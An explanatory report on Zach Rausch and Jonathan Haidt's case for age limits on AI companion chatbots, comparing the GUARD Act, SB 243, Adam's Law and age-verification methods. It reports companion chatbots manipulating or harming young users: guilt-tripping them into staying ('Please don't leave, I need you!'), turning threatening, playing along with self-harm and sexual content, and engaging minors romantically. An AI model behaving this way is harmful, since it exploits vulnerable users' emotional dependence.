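# Zach Rausch on age limits for AI companions and chatbots

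## Who Zach Rausch is and what he has published on AI companions

Zach Rausch researches how phones, social media and, more recently, chatbots affect children. He works at New York University's Stern School of Business with Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist whose bestseller *The Anxious Generation* (2024) links a rise in mental illness among young people to smartphones, social media and the loss of free play. Since August 2025, Rausch and Haidt have warned about AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants. In November 2025, they told parents not to give their children any.

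Haidt's research group at Stern, the Tech and Society Lab, lists Rausch as its managing director and chief researcher. He is also a senior research scientist at the university, according to a biographical note to *Social Media Companies Harm Young People*, an article by Haidt and Rausch in the Daily Wire. He had the more junior title of associate research scientist when the Child Mind Institute published its profile, *Zach Rausch, MS*. He has a master's degree in psychological science from the State University of New York at New Paltz. Before joining Haidt, he worked at the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design, and at Heterodox Academy, which promotes diversity of viewpoint in universities.

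Rausch was the lead researcher for *The Anxious Generation*. In a Washington Examiner interview, *Anxious Generation researcher says smartphones and helicopter parents are worsening youth mental health*, he summarized the book's thesis as "we've been overprotecting kids in the real world, but underprotecting them online." He also writes for and edits After Babel, Haidt's Substack newsletter, where he has published nearly all his work on AI. Most of his other work concerns social media. With Haidt and two colleagues, he wrote a critique arguing that three studies by Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski may have obscured social media's effects.

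### The four norms and the problem behind them

*The Anxious Generation* proposes four norms for families and schools:

- no smartphone before high school
- no social media before 16
- phone-free schools
- more independence and free play

They are meant to solve a collective action problem, in which each family would prefer to abstain but finds it hard to do so alone. For example, the parents of a twelve-year-old may think a smartphone would harm their child, but if every classmate has one, refusing leaves the child out of the group chat where friends make plans. So the parents give in, which makes refusing harder for the next family, and a whole class can end up with phones that most of the parents never wanted.

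Rausch made this the theme of a talk to Kentucky legislators. His slides, *Freeing The Anxious Generation*, are subtitled "Collective Action to Restore Healthy Childhood". Early in the talk, he asked his audience whether they wished bicycles or television had never existed. People seldom wish this about products they use freely, but Haidt and Rausch have written that most parents and half of all teenagers see social media as harmful and wish it did not exist. If that is right, many people use social media because everyone else does.

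Children miss out on less by going without a phone when the same rule applies to their peers. When a school bans phones, no pupil misses lunchtime messages that the others can read. When a group of parents agrees to wait until high school to give their children smartphones, no child in the group is the only one without one. The norm about free play also depends on other families taking part, since a child sent out alone may find nobody to play with.

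AI companions fit this account less well. A child can use a companion chatbot just as well when no classmates use it, while a social network is of little use to a child whose friends are elsewhere. A family that refuses a companion therefore gives up less. Some peer pressure may still arise, because users discuss companions with each other. The Reddit forum for Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, had more than 2.5 million members by August 2025. But the case for an age limit on companions has to rest more on harm to the individual child than the case for the phone norms did.

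### Companions and general-purpose chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to simulate an ongoing relationship with a friend, partner or confidant. The website of one such product, Replika, has shown a sample conversation in which a user asks the bot whether it is conscious and it answers "I am." According to Psychiatric Times (2026), AI companions usually have a name, a personality and a memory, and often have settings for the voice and for whether the character may flirt. Most are free at first and charge for extras such as voice calls.

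A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is one that a company sells for many tasks, though some people also use it for companionship. Mandy McLean makes a similar distinction in her After Babel essay *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts* (2025). She writes that companion apps differ from standard models like ChatGPT or Claude because they express affection and adapt to a user's emotional cues over time.

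The distinction depends on the maker's intent, but children do not always use a product as intended. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in Southern California, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the lawsuit his parents filed that August, he began by using it for homework and came to treat it as a confidant. OpenAI markets ChatGPT as an assistant (Stanford Report, 2025), so a rule limited to products sold as companions would not have covered it.

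A single app can also contain both a general-purpose chatbot and companions. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, added companion characters, including Ani, an anime girlfriend in a corset. McLean found that the only barrier to the features labelled 18+ was a settings toggle with an optional PIN. The app was rated 12+ at the time.

Haidt and Rausch do not consistently distinguish AI companions from chatbots. The advice to parents in their 2025 essay, *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, covers companions and AI toys. But the essay also refers to "AI chatbots and companions" together, and one of its most disturbing examples is a message that ChatGPT generated in a young man's final conversation with it. A parent could finish the essay unsure whether a 14-year-old may use ChatGPT for algebra.

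### The texts on AI, in date order

Rausch is credited on four After Babel texts that discuss AI, all of them with Haidt. For three of these, they wrote only the introduction: McLean's essay, Lerman and Chu's *Artificial Intimacy* (2025), and a chapter by the historian David Courtwright that After Babel reprinted in 2026.

| Date | Main text | Author of the main text | Rausch's part |
|---|---|---|---|
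| 6 August 2025 | *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts* | McLean | Joint introduction, signed "Jon and Zach" |
| 14 August 2025 | *Artificial Intimacy* | Lerman and Chu | Joint introduction, signed "Zach and Jon" |
| 24 November 2025 | *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions* | Haidt and Rausch | Co-author |
| 8 June 2026 | "Digital Addictions", a chapter of *The Age of Addiction* | David Courtwright, on After Babel | Joint introduction, signed "Jon & Zach" |

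McLean is an AI developer and former high school teacher with a doctorate in education and quantitative methods. In their introduction to her essay, Haidt and Rausch concede that nobody yet knows how AI companions will shape children's emotional development. They say that what they do know comes largely from social media, where companies gained access to children without their parents' knowledge or consent, and business models that maximise engagement led to widespread addiction. They conclude that the industry cannot be trusted to make its chatbots safe for children. They complain that lawmakers let social media companies operate with "no need for age verification", meaning a check stronger than the birth date a user types in, but Haidt and Rausch propose no rule for AI. The post's call for an age limit comes from McLean, who asks policymakers for age restrictions on companions with "real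 consequences" behind them.

The second introduction is even more tentative. It precedes an essay by Kristina Lerman, a professor of informatics at Indiana University, and Minh Duc (David) Chu, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, which reports on more than 30,000 snippets of chatbot conversation that users had posted on Reddit. Haidt and Rausch ask whether AI friends, therapists and sex partners will rescue young people from loneliness or make them more solitary, and whether such relationships will build social skills or warp them. But they call the rise of "artificial intimacy" a likely turning point for humanity, and they promise to return to the subject periodically.

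Three more guest pieces followed that month. Gaia Bernstein argued on 20 August for using lawsuits and regulation early, while companies are still settling their business models. Casey Mock wrote on 22 August about a Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents, which permitted the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The third piece, published on 26 August, was Sherry Turkle's preface to the tenth anniversary edition of her book *Reclaiming Conversation*. Haidt and Rausch published these essays and later recommended them, which is good evidence that they sympathise with the arguments, but the arguments are Bernstein's, Mock's and Turkle's.

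The November essay is the only one of the four texts in which Rausch helped to write the main argument, which is that companies should have to show a product is safe before children get it. Excerpts from the five August pieces fill the second half. Haidt and Rausch write as "we" almost throughout, but the central instruction, in capital letters, begins with "my message to parents is simple", and they don't say whose message it is. They do mark a change of speaker in the Courtwright introduction, where Haidt tells a story about himself and the text reads "I (Jon)". Perhaps one of them drafted the passage in the November essay and nobody changed the pronoun. Since both names appear at the top, it is fair to attribute the view to both men rather than to either one alone.

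Courtwright's chapter is mostly about older technology. He coined the phrase "limbic capitalism" for an economic system in which industries get people to consume too much of a rewarding product by exploiting the brain's limbic system, which regulates emotion, motivation and memory. One of his cases is the slot machine. In 1984 the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas installed machines with microprocessors, which allowed larger potential jackpots, and staff found that they doubled revenue compared with the older models.

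In their introduction, Haidt and Rausch write that "we know for certain" that AI will supercharge limbic capitalism, because AI companies must earn back the enormous sums they owe their investors. This is much more confident than the August 2025 statement, but one can be sure that companies are under pressure to keep users hooked without knowing how a companion affects a child's development. "For certain" is still strong language for a forecast, and the introduction doesn't mention AI companions or offer evidence about any AI products to support it.

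None of the four texts gives an age at which a young person is old enough for an AI companion. The November essay refers to "children" and, in places, to adolescents. *The Anxious Generation* was much more specific about social media, setting the minimum age at 16.

### What each man has said alone

After the November essay, Rausch went back to publishing on phones and social media. His 2026 posts on After Babel include a January catalogue of research on social media's harms, written with Haidt, and a July defence of Australia's social media policy, written with Haidt and Ravi Iyer, a research adviser to the lab. They also include a September review of the evidence on phone-free schools, written with Haidt, Carmen Lim and Emma Park.

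Haidt has gone further on his own. On 1 December 2025, a week after the essay on companions, he published "The Devil's Plan to Ruin the Next Generation", for which he had asked ChatGPT how it would destroy America's youth. In June 2026 he posted a TED talk urging people to become "techno-skeptics". By October, in the Brookings podcast episode *Parenting in an AI revolution* (2026), he was describing AI as the largest disrupter of childhood yet. Rausch is not credited on any of these, though he may well agree with all of them.

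In his solo appearances, the Kentucky talk and press interviews, Rausch discusses phones and social media but gives no separate position on AI companions, so his views on that subject are known only through what he has written with Haidt. When Fortune asked him about criticism of *The Anxious Generation*, he called the dispute "a normal academic debate" and said he was "totally open to the idea that maybe we're somewhat wrong" about how much of the past decade's change phones and social media can explain. He stood by the core claim that they had substantially increased anxiety, depression and self-harm among young people.

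## The case for keeping children off AI companions

The November 2025 essay is mainly about the burden of proof, the question of who must produce evidence first. A company can usually sell a new consumer product until critics show that it does harm. Haidt and Rausch want to reverse this for technologies that radically change childhood. Society should presume that such a technology is harmful until someone shows that it is safe. They give four reasons for treating AI companions this way:

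1. The companies earn money by keeping users engaged, and they have a poor record with children.
2. Nobody can fully explain why language models behave as they do.
3. Companions will replace human relationships rather than add to them.
4. Scientists often take decades to agree that a technology is harmful.

### The companies and their chatbots

There is good evidence for distrusting the companies. The essay's main example is Meta's internal rules on "romantic or sensual" chats with children, which included sample replies. Meta classed as acceptable a romantic reply to a user who had just mentioned being in high school. Someone at Meta had to write that example, so it reveals a good deal about the company's judgement, though not how often its chatbots held such conversations.

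McLean tried Character.AI in 2025, with one account registered to an 18-year-old and another to a 13-year-old. She describes four characters that the app recommended to the older account. Three of them were also available to the younger one, including one that had turned threatening when she tried to end the chat. She also cites the company's figure that users who send a first message spend an average of more than two hours on the platform. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) quotes a companion that responded to a user's attempt to leave with "Please don't leave, I need you!"

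Haidt and Rausch are right that chatbots are opaque, but this supports less than they suggest. Language models learn from text instead of following a programmer's rules, so their makers can't predict every reply. But doctors prescribe some medicines without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown their effects. Opacity is a reason to test chatbots thoroughly before children use them. Opacity also has little to do with the Meta case, in which people wrote the rules.

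Haidt and Rausch ask us to imagine that intelligent aliens landed tomorrow and seemed to want to help us. Would we send our children to play with them, or let adolescents fall in love with them, before we were highly confident that they were safe? Most parents would say no, and the example fairly shows that a friendly first impression tells us little about something so unfamiliar. But chatbots, unlike the aliens, are made by companies that can test and change them, and courts can hold those companies responsible.

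The aliens in the example have also only just arrived, whereas American teenagers were already using AI companions. In a nationally representative 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of those aged 13 to 17 had tried one and more than half used one regularly. An age limit would therefore take companions away from many teenagers, which is harder than preventing them from starting.

### Where the age of 18 comes from

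The November essay gives no age. McLean recommends "no access before age 18" in a list of advice to parents. She bases this on the companions' "current design and lack of safeguards", so she would presumably reconsider if the products changed. The introduction by Haidt and Rausch does not mention an age, so it would be wrong to cite 18 as Rausch's own proposal.

Neither McLean's essay nor the November one explains why the minimum age for companions should be 18, two years higher than the four norms' minimum of 16 for social media. McLean comes closest by saying that companions mimic intimacy, fuel emotional dependence and may pose deeper risks than social media. That could justify a higher age, but not 18 in particular. Brain development doesn't point to 18 either, since Bernstein notes that the prefrontal cortex, which governs impulse control and planning, does not fully mature until the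 mid-twenties.

Perhaps 18 seemed the natural age for a product with so much sexual content. Sexual role-play was among the first things Character.AI recommended to McLean, and the precedents she mentions include a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. But the two limits are awkward together, because a 16-year-old could open a Snapchat account but might not be allowed to talk to My AI, the chatbot inside it, which Bernstein counts among the products with companion features.

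### Do companions replace human relationships?

In their November essay, Haidt and Rausch write that "we can be confident" that chatbots will replace children's human relationships. Three months earlier, in their introduction to Lerman and Chu, they had treated this as an open question. They don't cite any new finding in the essay that would settle it. In a footnote, they call the research literature "still very sparse" and say that no study has demonstrated durable or long-term effects.

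The same footnote cites several short-term studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness and, in a few cases, users reported less depression or fewer suicidal thoughts. Haidt and Rausch discount these results because the researchers usually compared chatbots with being alone or with other digital activities, such as watching YouTube, rather than with human company. Most of the studies also tested therapy-style or task-oriented bots. These criticisms are reasonable and weaken the evidence for benefits, but they aren't evidence that chatbots replace human company.

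The main study in the footnote is by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing. The link was concentrated among people with small offline social networks, people who used the chatbots intensively and people who disclosed a lot about themselves. This is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, since someone with few friends may already be unhappy and turn to a chatbot for that reason.

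McLean relies on a four-week randomized trial with 981 adults. Randomization can show cause and effect only for what researchers assign at random, and the participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less likely to spend time with people face to face, though lonely people may have chatted more because they were lonely. McLean correctly writes that heavier use was "associated" with these outcomes, but in the next sentence she calls them "effects".

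She also cites a study of 1,006 adult Replika users, most of them students, in which 8% of users overall and 13% of those in crisis said the companion had displaced their in-person relationships. People may not notice they are drifting away from their friends, and adults may cope better than children. Still, the 8% figure counts against being confident that companions generally replace people.

Lerman and Chu studied conversations directly, using content moderation tools to search their 30,000 Reddit excerpts for harassment, graphic sexual content, and references to violence and self-harm. More than a quarter of the dialogues contained serious forms of harm, and the chatbots often played along. But as Lerman and Chu acknowledge, users chose which excerpts to post, and probably picked the ones they found memorable or unsettling. The study is good evidence that companions can behave this way,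 but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use or how the conversations affected anyone.

### The surveys of 2026

More recent surveys have much larger samples of young people, but they have not settled the matter. In the largest, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and these users reported more loneliness (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. They found that online friendships tended to complement in-person ones, but leave open whether AI companionship does the same.

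The Jed Foundation (2026), an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. More than one in ten talked to AI for companionship, and nearly three in five had used it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. Students who used AI in these ways had poorer mental health and more history of suicidal thoughts and behaviors. All the students surveyed attended schools enrolled in the foundation's programs, so they may not be typical of American students.

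Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data don't show whether AI use contributes to distress or whether distressed students turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks both may be happening, based on preliminary data. She and her colleagues have a study of middle schoolers in one state awaiting publication.

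Common Sense Media surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot or companion, including 36% of the 9-year-olds, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The survey question combined companions with general-purpose chatbots, so these figures would include a child who had only asked ChatGPT about fractions.

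Such differences in wording make it easy to overstate how many children have an AI friend. The 2025 figure of 72% is for teenagers who had ever tried a companion. Bernstein notes that only 33% in the same survey had used AI for personal interactions such as emotional support, friendship or romance.

The evidence does not justify the essay's confidence about replacement. But the argument for presuming harm doesn't depend on that confidence, and Haidt and Rausch would have done better to leave it out. A precaution makes sense when the possible harm is serious, the evidence is uncertain and waiting does little harm. The possible harm here is serious, and later findings can't undo it. Sewell Setzer, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI at 14 and died by suicide in February 2024, after becoming attached to a character that simulated a romantic partner. His mother's lawsuit alleges that his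 mental health declined sharply after he started using the app. A single case can't show how common such harm is.

### What waiting would cost

Some teenagers may lose a lot by waiting. In *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, a report for the American Institute for Boys and Men, Gill calls a blanket ban a "blunt tool" that could deprive vulnerable teenagers of the only listener they regularly use. He cites a British survey in which a quarter of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, compared with 9% of all children. American schools have one counselor for every 376 students, while the recommended ratio is one for every 250. In the study of Replika users, 3% said that the companion had halted their suicidal thoughts. These were about 30 adults describing their own experience, but it would be callous to ignore them.

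But companions may be most dangerous to the same teenagers. Gill himself says that vulnerable users are more likely to chat for hours, substitute AI for human contact and suffer when they lose access. Young people who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely to belong to a group that Surgo Health, a research company, calls "emotionally entangled" with AI, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. This could mean that AI reaches the young people who most need support, or that it makes their isolation worse.

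Gill wants companies to "prove then scale", with evidence that their products do no net harm to young people's development, particularly that of vulnerable boys. Haidt and Rausch propose a similar burden of proof, but they and Gill disagree about what should happen until companies meet it. Gill would prefer restrictions that leave room for safer designs, such as a companion that helps a boy rehearse a difficult conversation and then encourages him to have it with a real person.

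Gill also objects that age is a "crude proxy" for risk. Many people become vulnerable when they leave school or home, which is when an age limit would stop protecting them, while many younger teenagers have friends and family to support them. The Jed Foundation's *Tech Companies and Policymakers Must Safeguard Youth Mental Health in AI Technologies* similarly states, "Age alone is not a reliable marker of readiness for these tools."

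The foundation still wants to ban companions for minors, except under strict clinical supervision. Its position is consistent, because age can be a poor measure of readiness and still be the only one that a company or a court can apply to millions of people. The exception also addresses part of Gill's concern, because it would let researchers and therapists offer a companion to an isolated teenager while watching for harm.

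### How far the comparison with social media goes

Haidt and Rausch treat social media as a lesson society has already learned. Their critics do not accept that social media caused the decline in young people's mental health, and even Bernstein, who thinks the evidence is strong enough to act on, acknowledges that scientists still debate it. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), a Fingerlakes1.com article on what appears to be the Gallup study, reports that wellbeing was more strongly linked to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. If social media did less damage than Haidt and Rausch believe, it gives less reason to worry about AI.

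The products also work differently. Lerman and Chu blame social media for exploiting the way young people compare themselves with others, whereas a companion carries on a private conversation and reflects the user's mood back. It may do harm by being too agreeable, but research on Instagram can't establish that. Chatbots also don't seem to have the same hold on children so far. In the Common Sense Media census, only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot". Of all the young people surveyed, 4% named ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without, while 32% of teenagers named YouTube. Companions designed for attachment might well score higher.

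The comparison is more convincing when it concerns the companies. Meta offers both social media and AI companions, and a company that profits from attention has similar incentives in either business. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor and causing her harm. The verdict concerned one young woman and can't settle what social media did to a generation. But it is a good reason to make such companies produce evidence for their assurances.

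### What evidence could lift a restriction

Haidt and Rausch do not say what would show that a companion is safe. Bernstein, a legal scholar, has since tried to fill this gap by arguing that lawmakers should think of bans on companions for minors as product recalls. A carmaker can sell a recalled model again once it has fixed the faulty brakes. A company could likewise offer its companion to children again after redesigning it to meet safety standards.

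Bernstein would require companies to show three things before a new companion goes on sale:

- It has working guardrails against harms such as self-harm and sexual exploitation.
- It does not foster excessive use.
- It does not displace human relationships.

Products already on the market would have to meet similar standards after a recall. She points out that a refusal need not be final. The US Food and Drug Administration sends back more than a third of drug applications with a list of deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. Software is also easier to fix than a car, because the maker can change or disable a harmful feature remotely. But no American agency has the authority to recall an AI companion, so Congress would probably have to grant it.

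The proposal answers the complaint that a ban is permanent, and it gives companies a reason to pay for research. But some of the three requirements are much harder to test than others. A company could check its guardrails within weeks by running thousands of simulated conversations, and excessive use would show up in its own records. Displacement is much harder to test. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026), three Cornell researchers have warned that the harm may be cumulative. Even if no single conversation goes wrong, a chatbot could gradually crowd out a child's friends and family, which a short safety trial would miss.

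Bernstein doesn't specify how long a trial should last, what it should measure or how much displacement would be too much. Gill proposes following users for 6 to 18 months to see whether their contact with other people falls as their use of companions rises, and comparing the social development of adolescents who use companions often, occasionally or never. He thinks a full program of such studies could inform decisions within two years. The comparison would still have the weakness of the existing surveys, since lonelier teenagers might choose to use companions more. A randomized trial would avoid this problem, but it would give some minors a product that the law presumes to be harmful, so it would need close supervision and a way to stop early.

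The bans that Bernstein wants to reinterpret also differ from a recall. A recalled car is still a car after it is repaired, whereas these bans prohibit companionship itself for minors. A company could comply by removing the features that make its product a companion, but it could not win an exemption by proving that the companion is safe. If lawmakers want the restriction to be lifted when there is evidence of safety, they will have to write that into the law.

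## Age checks and design rules, compared with the GUARD Act and SB 243

Rausch has put his name to very little writing about the law. In their August 2025 introduction to McLean's essay, he and Haidt complain about inadequate age verification, which suggests they think makers of AI companions should check ages. But they don't say how, or which products should be closed to a child who fails the check.

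McLean is more specific. In the essay itself, she asks policymakers to:

- set age restrictions on companions, with real consequences for companies
- require robust age verification that protects privacy
- remove sexualized or manipulative characters from platforms open to young people
- set design standards that put young people's safety first

Her last two requests would matter little if nobody under 18 could use these products. She recommends a minimum age of 18 only to parents, so she may expect the law to leave some products open to teenagers. Her list combines a limit on who may use a product with design duties, which are legal requirements for how the product behaves. The federal GUARD Act relies mainly on an age limit, and California's SB 243 on design duties.

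In November 2025 a coalition of child safety, family and consumer groups said only adults should have access to chatbots that build relationships with users or otherwise behave like humans, according to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions*. The coalition included Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, American Compass and Haidt's organization, The Anxious Generation. Under its proposal, companies would have to use "reasonable" age verification. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general would enforce the rules, and injured people could sue companies through a private right of action. The coalition would consider exempting therapeutic chatbots if regulators treated them as medical devices or a doctor supervised their use.

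Rausch is linked to the current bills through this coalition. Axios names Haidt but not Rausch, so the recommendations are evidence of what the organization wants, but not of what Rausch thinks about either bill.

### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act in October 2025, with cosponsors from both parties. The Record reported that the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously. By late June 2026, it was awaiting a full Senate vote.

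The committee rewrote the bill before sending it to the Senate. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both versions. The original would have required companies to verify the age of everyone who used almost any chatbot, including an adult asking ChatGPT for a recipe. The digital rights group EFF called this an "age-gating mandate". The current text requires age checks only for AI companions, which addresses part of EFF's complaint.

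A company would have to verify the age of every companion user and block anyone under 18. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, the company would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner passed the age check. It would then have to repeat the checks periodically. Each violation could cost the company up to $250,000.

Some provisions cover all chatbots. Chatbots would have to disclose at the start of every conversation that they are not human, and none could claim to be a licensed professional such as a therapist. It would become a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them toward suicide or violence.

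Axios notes that the coalition's recommendations resemble the GUARD Act, but they are similar mostly in the ban. The bill has no private right of action. It relies on the US Attorney General instead of the FTC for enforcement, and state attorneys general could obtain court orders but not penalties. It is stricter than the coalition's recommendations in one respect, because it has no express exemption for therapeutic chatbots.

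### SB 243 and Adam's Law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as the first state law on companion chatbots with specific protections for young people. The law neither bans minors nor requires age checks.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. The company must also have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and referring users to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to have sex. People injured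 by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

These protections for minors were weak. A company that never asked a user's age could say it didn't know it. The rule on sexual content did not cover romantic role-play in words, such as the "romantic or sensual" chats that Meta's internal rules allowed. Common Sense Media, a member of the coalition, withdrew its support for the bill because of "industry-friendly exemptions", the news site ArcaMax reported.

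In September 2026 Newsom signed a much stronger law, SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's rules for known minors. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the California teenager who confided in ChatGPT before his suicide. Most of its requirements take effect in July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that admit minors must turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations by default, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child could switch to another company's chatbot after two hours.

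Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- expressing romantic interest in a child
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions
- claiming a special relationship with the child
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or flattering the child excessively

A chatbot that obeyed all these rules would hardly be a companion. Companies can also avoid most of the law by excluding minors. They would then only have to check ages and publish a description of how they do it, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. Some makers of companions may find this easier than redesigning their products, so a law about design could keep many children from using companions.

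OpenAI supported Adam's Law because it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules that let it keep teenage users, but that doesn't make the rules bad.

| | Coalition | GUARD Act (2026 text) | SB 243 as signed | Adam's Law |
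|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can minors use companions? | No, except perhaps therapeutic ones | No | Yes | Yes, with limits |
| Age check | "Reasonable" verification | Everyone who uses a companion | None | Everyone, unless all users get the child protections |
| Who can go to court | FTC, state attorneys general, injured people | US Attorney General; state attorneys general for court orders | Injured people | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
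| Status | Proposed November 2025 | Awaiting Senate vote in June 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Most duties begin July 2027 |

Other lawmakers are similarly divided. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a ban on AI companions for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The same month, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a framework for safety, privacy and "parental empowerment".

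The GUARD Act would leave in place any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users. California's law might fail that test where it allows minors to use chatbots that the federal law would bar them from using. But companies could probably obey both laws by excluding minors from any chatbot that meets the federal definition of a companion and applying California's rules to their other chatbots.

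### What a ban does that a design duty doesn't

The GUARD Act would require a company to turn away a 15-year-old who wants to talk to a romantic character. Under Adam's Law, she could talk to the character for an hour, but it should not flirt with her, and by default it would not remember her the next day.

A ban is easier to understand and doesn't require a company to predict everything its chatbot might generate. But if the girl passes the age check with her older sister's ID, she gets the adult version. She would get it in California too, unless the company had chosen to apply the child protections to everyone, which makes the age check much less important.

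Neither law shifts the burden of proof quite as Haidt and Rausch want. The GUARD Act presumes that companions are harmful to minors but gives companies no way to prove otherwise. Adam's Law requires a company to write its own risk assessment before releasing a new chatbot. Independent auditors then check whether the company has complied with the law, but a company could comply without showing that its chatbot is good for children or even harmless.

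### Which products count as companions?

The coalition's test is whether a chatbot's behavior could lead someone to believe that it has "humanity, sentience, emotions or desires". The GUARD Act defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and does at least one of three things: shows lasting affection, engages with a user's emotional disclosures, or has a persistent identity and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. California's definition, which SB 243 and Adam's Law share, covers AI that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several conversations.

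A role-play character that acts as a user's boyfriend meets all three definitions. A toy bear probably does too, if it runs on a language model, remembers the child and says it missed her. California exempts stand-alone voice assistants, but not those that sustain relationships or are likely to provoke an emotional response. A bear that only plays recorded phrases meets none of the definitions.

A homework tutor that explains fractions in a neutral tone should also be exempt. But many educational products have a cartoon character who greets pupils by name and encourages them. If the character also seemed to be the child's friend, the GUARD Act might apply. The Record reports that critics fear the bill's broad language could stop children from using chatbots for homework.

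General-purpose chatbots with memory are the hardest case. A 16-year-old who uses ChatGPT for chemistry might tell it that her boyfriend has left her. It responds sympathetically and asks the next day how she is. Because she has made an emotional disclosure, a court applying the GUARD Act would have to decide whether the chatbot had simulated an emotional interaction or merely been polite. Eichen and Leong expect California's definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it.

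A broad definition does less damage in California than under the GUARD Act, because a company in California can keep its young users if it follows the rules, while under the GUARD Act it would lose all of them. To stay outside the definition, a company might train its chatbot to change the subject whenever a teenager mentioned her feelings, which could be unkind and occasionally dangerous.

### Ways to check a user's age

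Typed birth dates are easy to fake. When McLean tested Character.AI, it withheld only one character from the account she had registered with a younger age, and a real 13-year-old could have reached that character by typing an earlier birth year. Character.AI later announced, in October 2025, that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

The GUARD Act and California's proposed rules for chatbots on the web would both bar companies from relying on a birth date alone to check a user's age, but companies would have several other options.

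An identity document is the most reliable proof of age, but it creates a serious privacy risk. Hackers who stole the records could link people's names to a service where they had discussed sex, illness or suicide. Some adults also have no suitable document. The GUARD Act would require companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it in transit and not sell it. But companies would have to handle such data each time they repeated the check.

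Facial age estimation uses software to guess someone's age from a picture. It doesn't need a name, but it can make mistakes because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can look the same. If a service with 10 million adult users mistook 5% of them for minors, 500,000 adults would have to prove their age another way or lose access.

Eichen and Leong explain that California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account and to send apps only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. This reveals little and spares people from showing ID to every app. But the bracket is only as accurate as the age entered at setup, so California still partly relies on people telling the truth, though a parent is more likely than a child to set up a phone. The GUARD Act's examples of acceptable checks include age information from a phone only if it comes from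 verified identification.

Cryptographic methods may offer the best privacy. They let a user prove she is over 18 without revealing her name or birth date to the chatbot company, though someone still has to confirm her age first.

Children will get around some of these checks. McLean reports that after Britain began requiring age checks for pornography and other high-risk content, teenagers turned to virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. But she also reports millions of age checks a day there.

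### Evidence from Australia

Australia provides the best test so far of whether a national age limit can work, although it concerns social media. Since December 2025, platforms there have had to prevent under-16s from having accounts. Ravi Iyer, Haidt and Rausch reviewed five early studies in *Australia’s Social Media Policy Is Succeeding* (After Babel, July 2026). The two that asked teenagers whether they used the platforms at all found declines of 9% and 27%. The Australian regulator asked about accounts and found declines of 30–36% on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. A Molly Rose Foundation survey found that 39% of 12- to 15-year-olds who had previously had accounts no longer had any.

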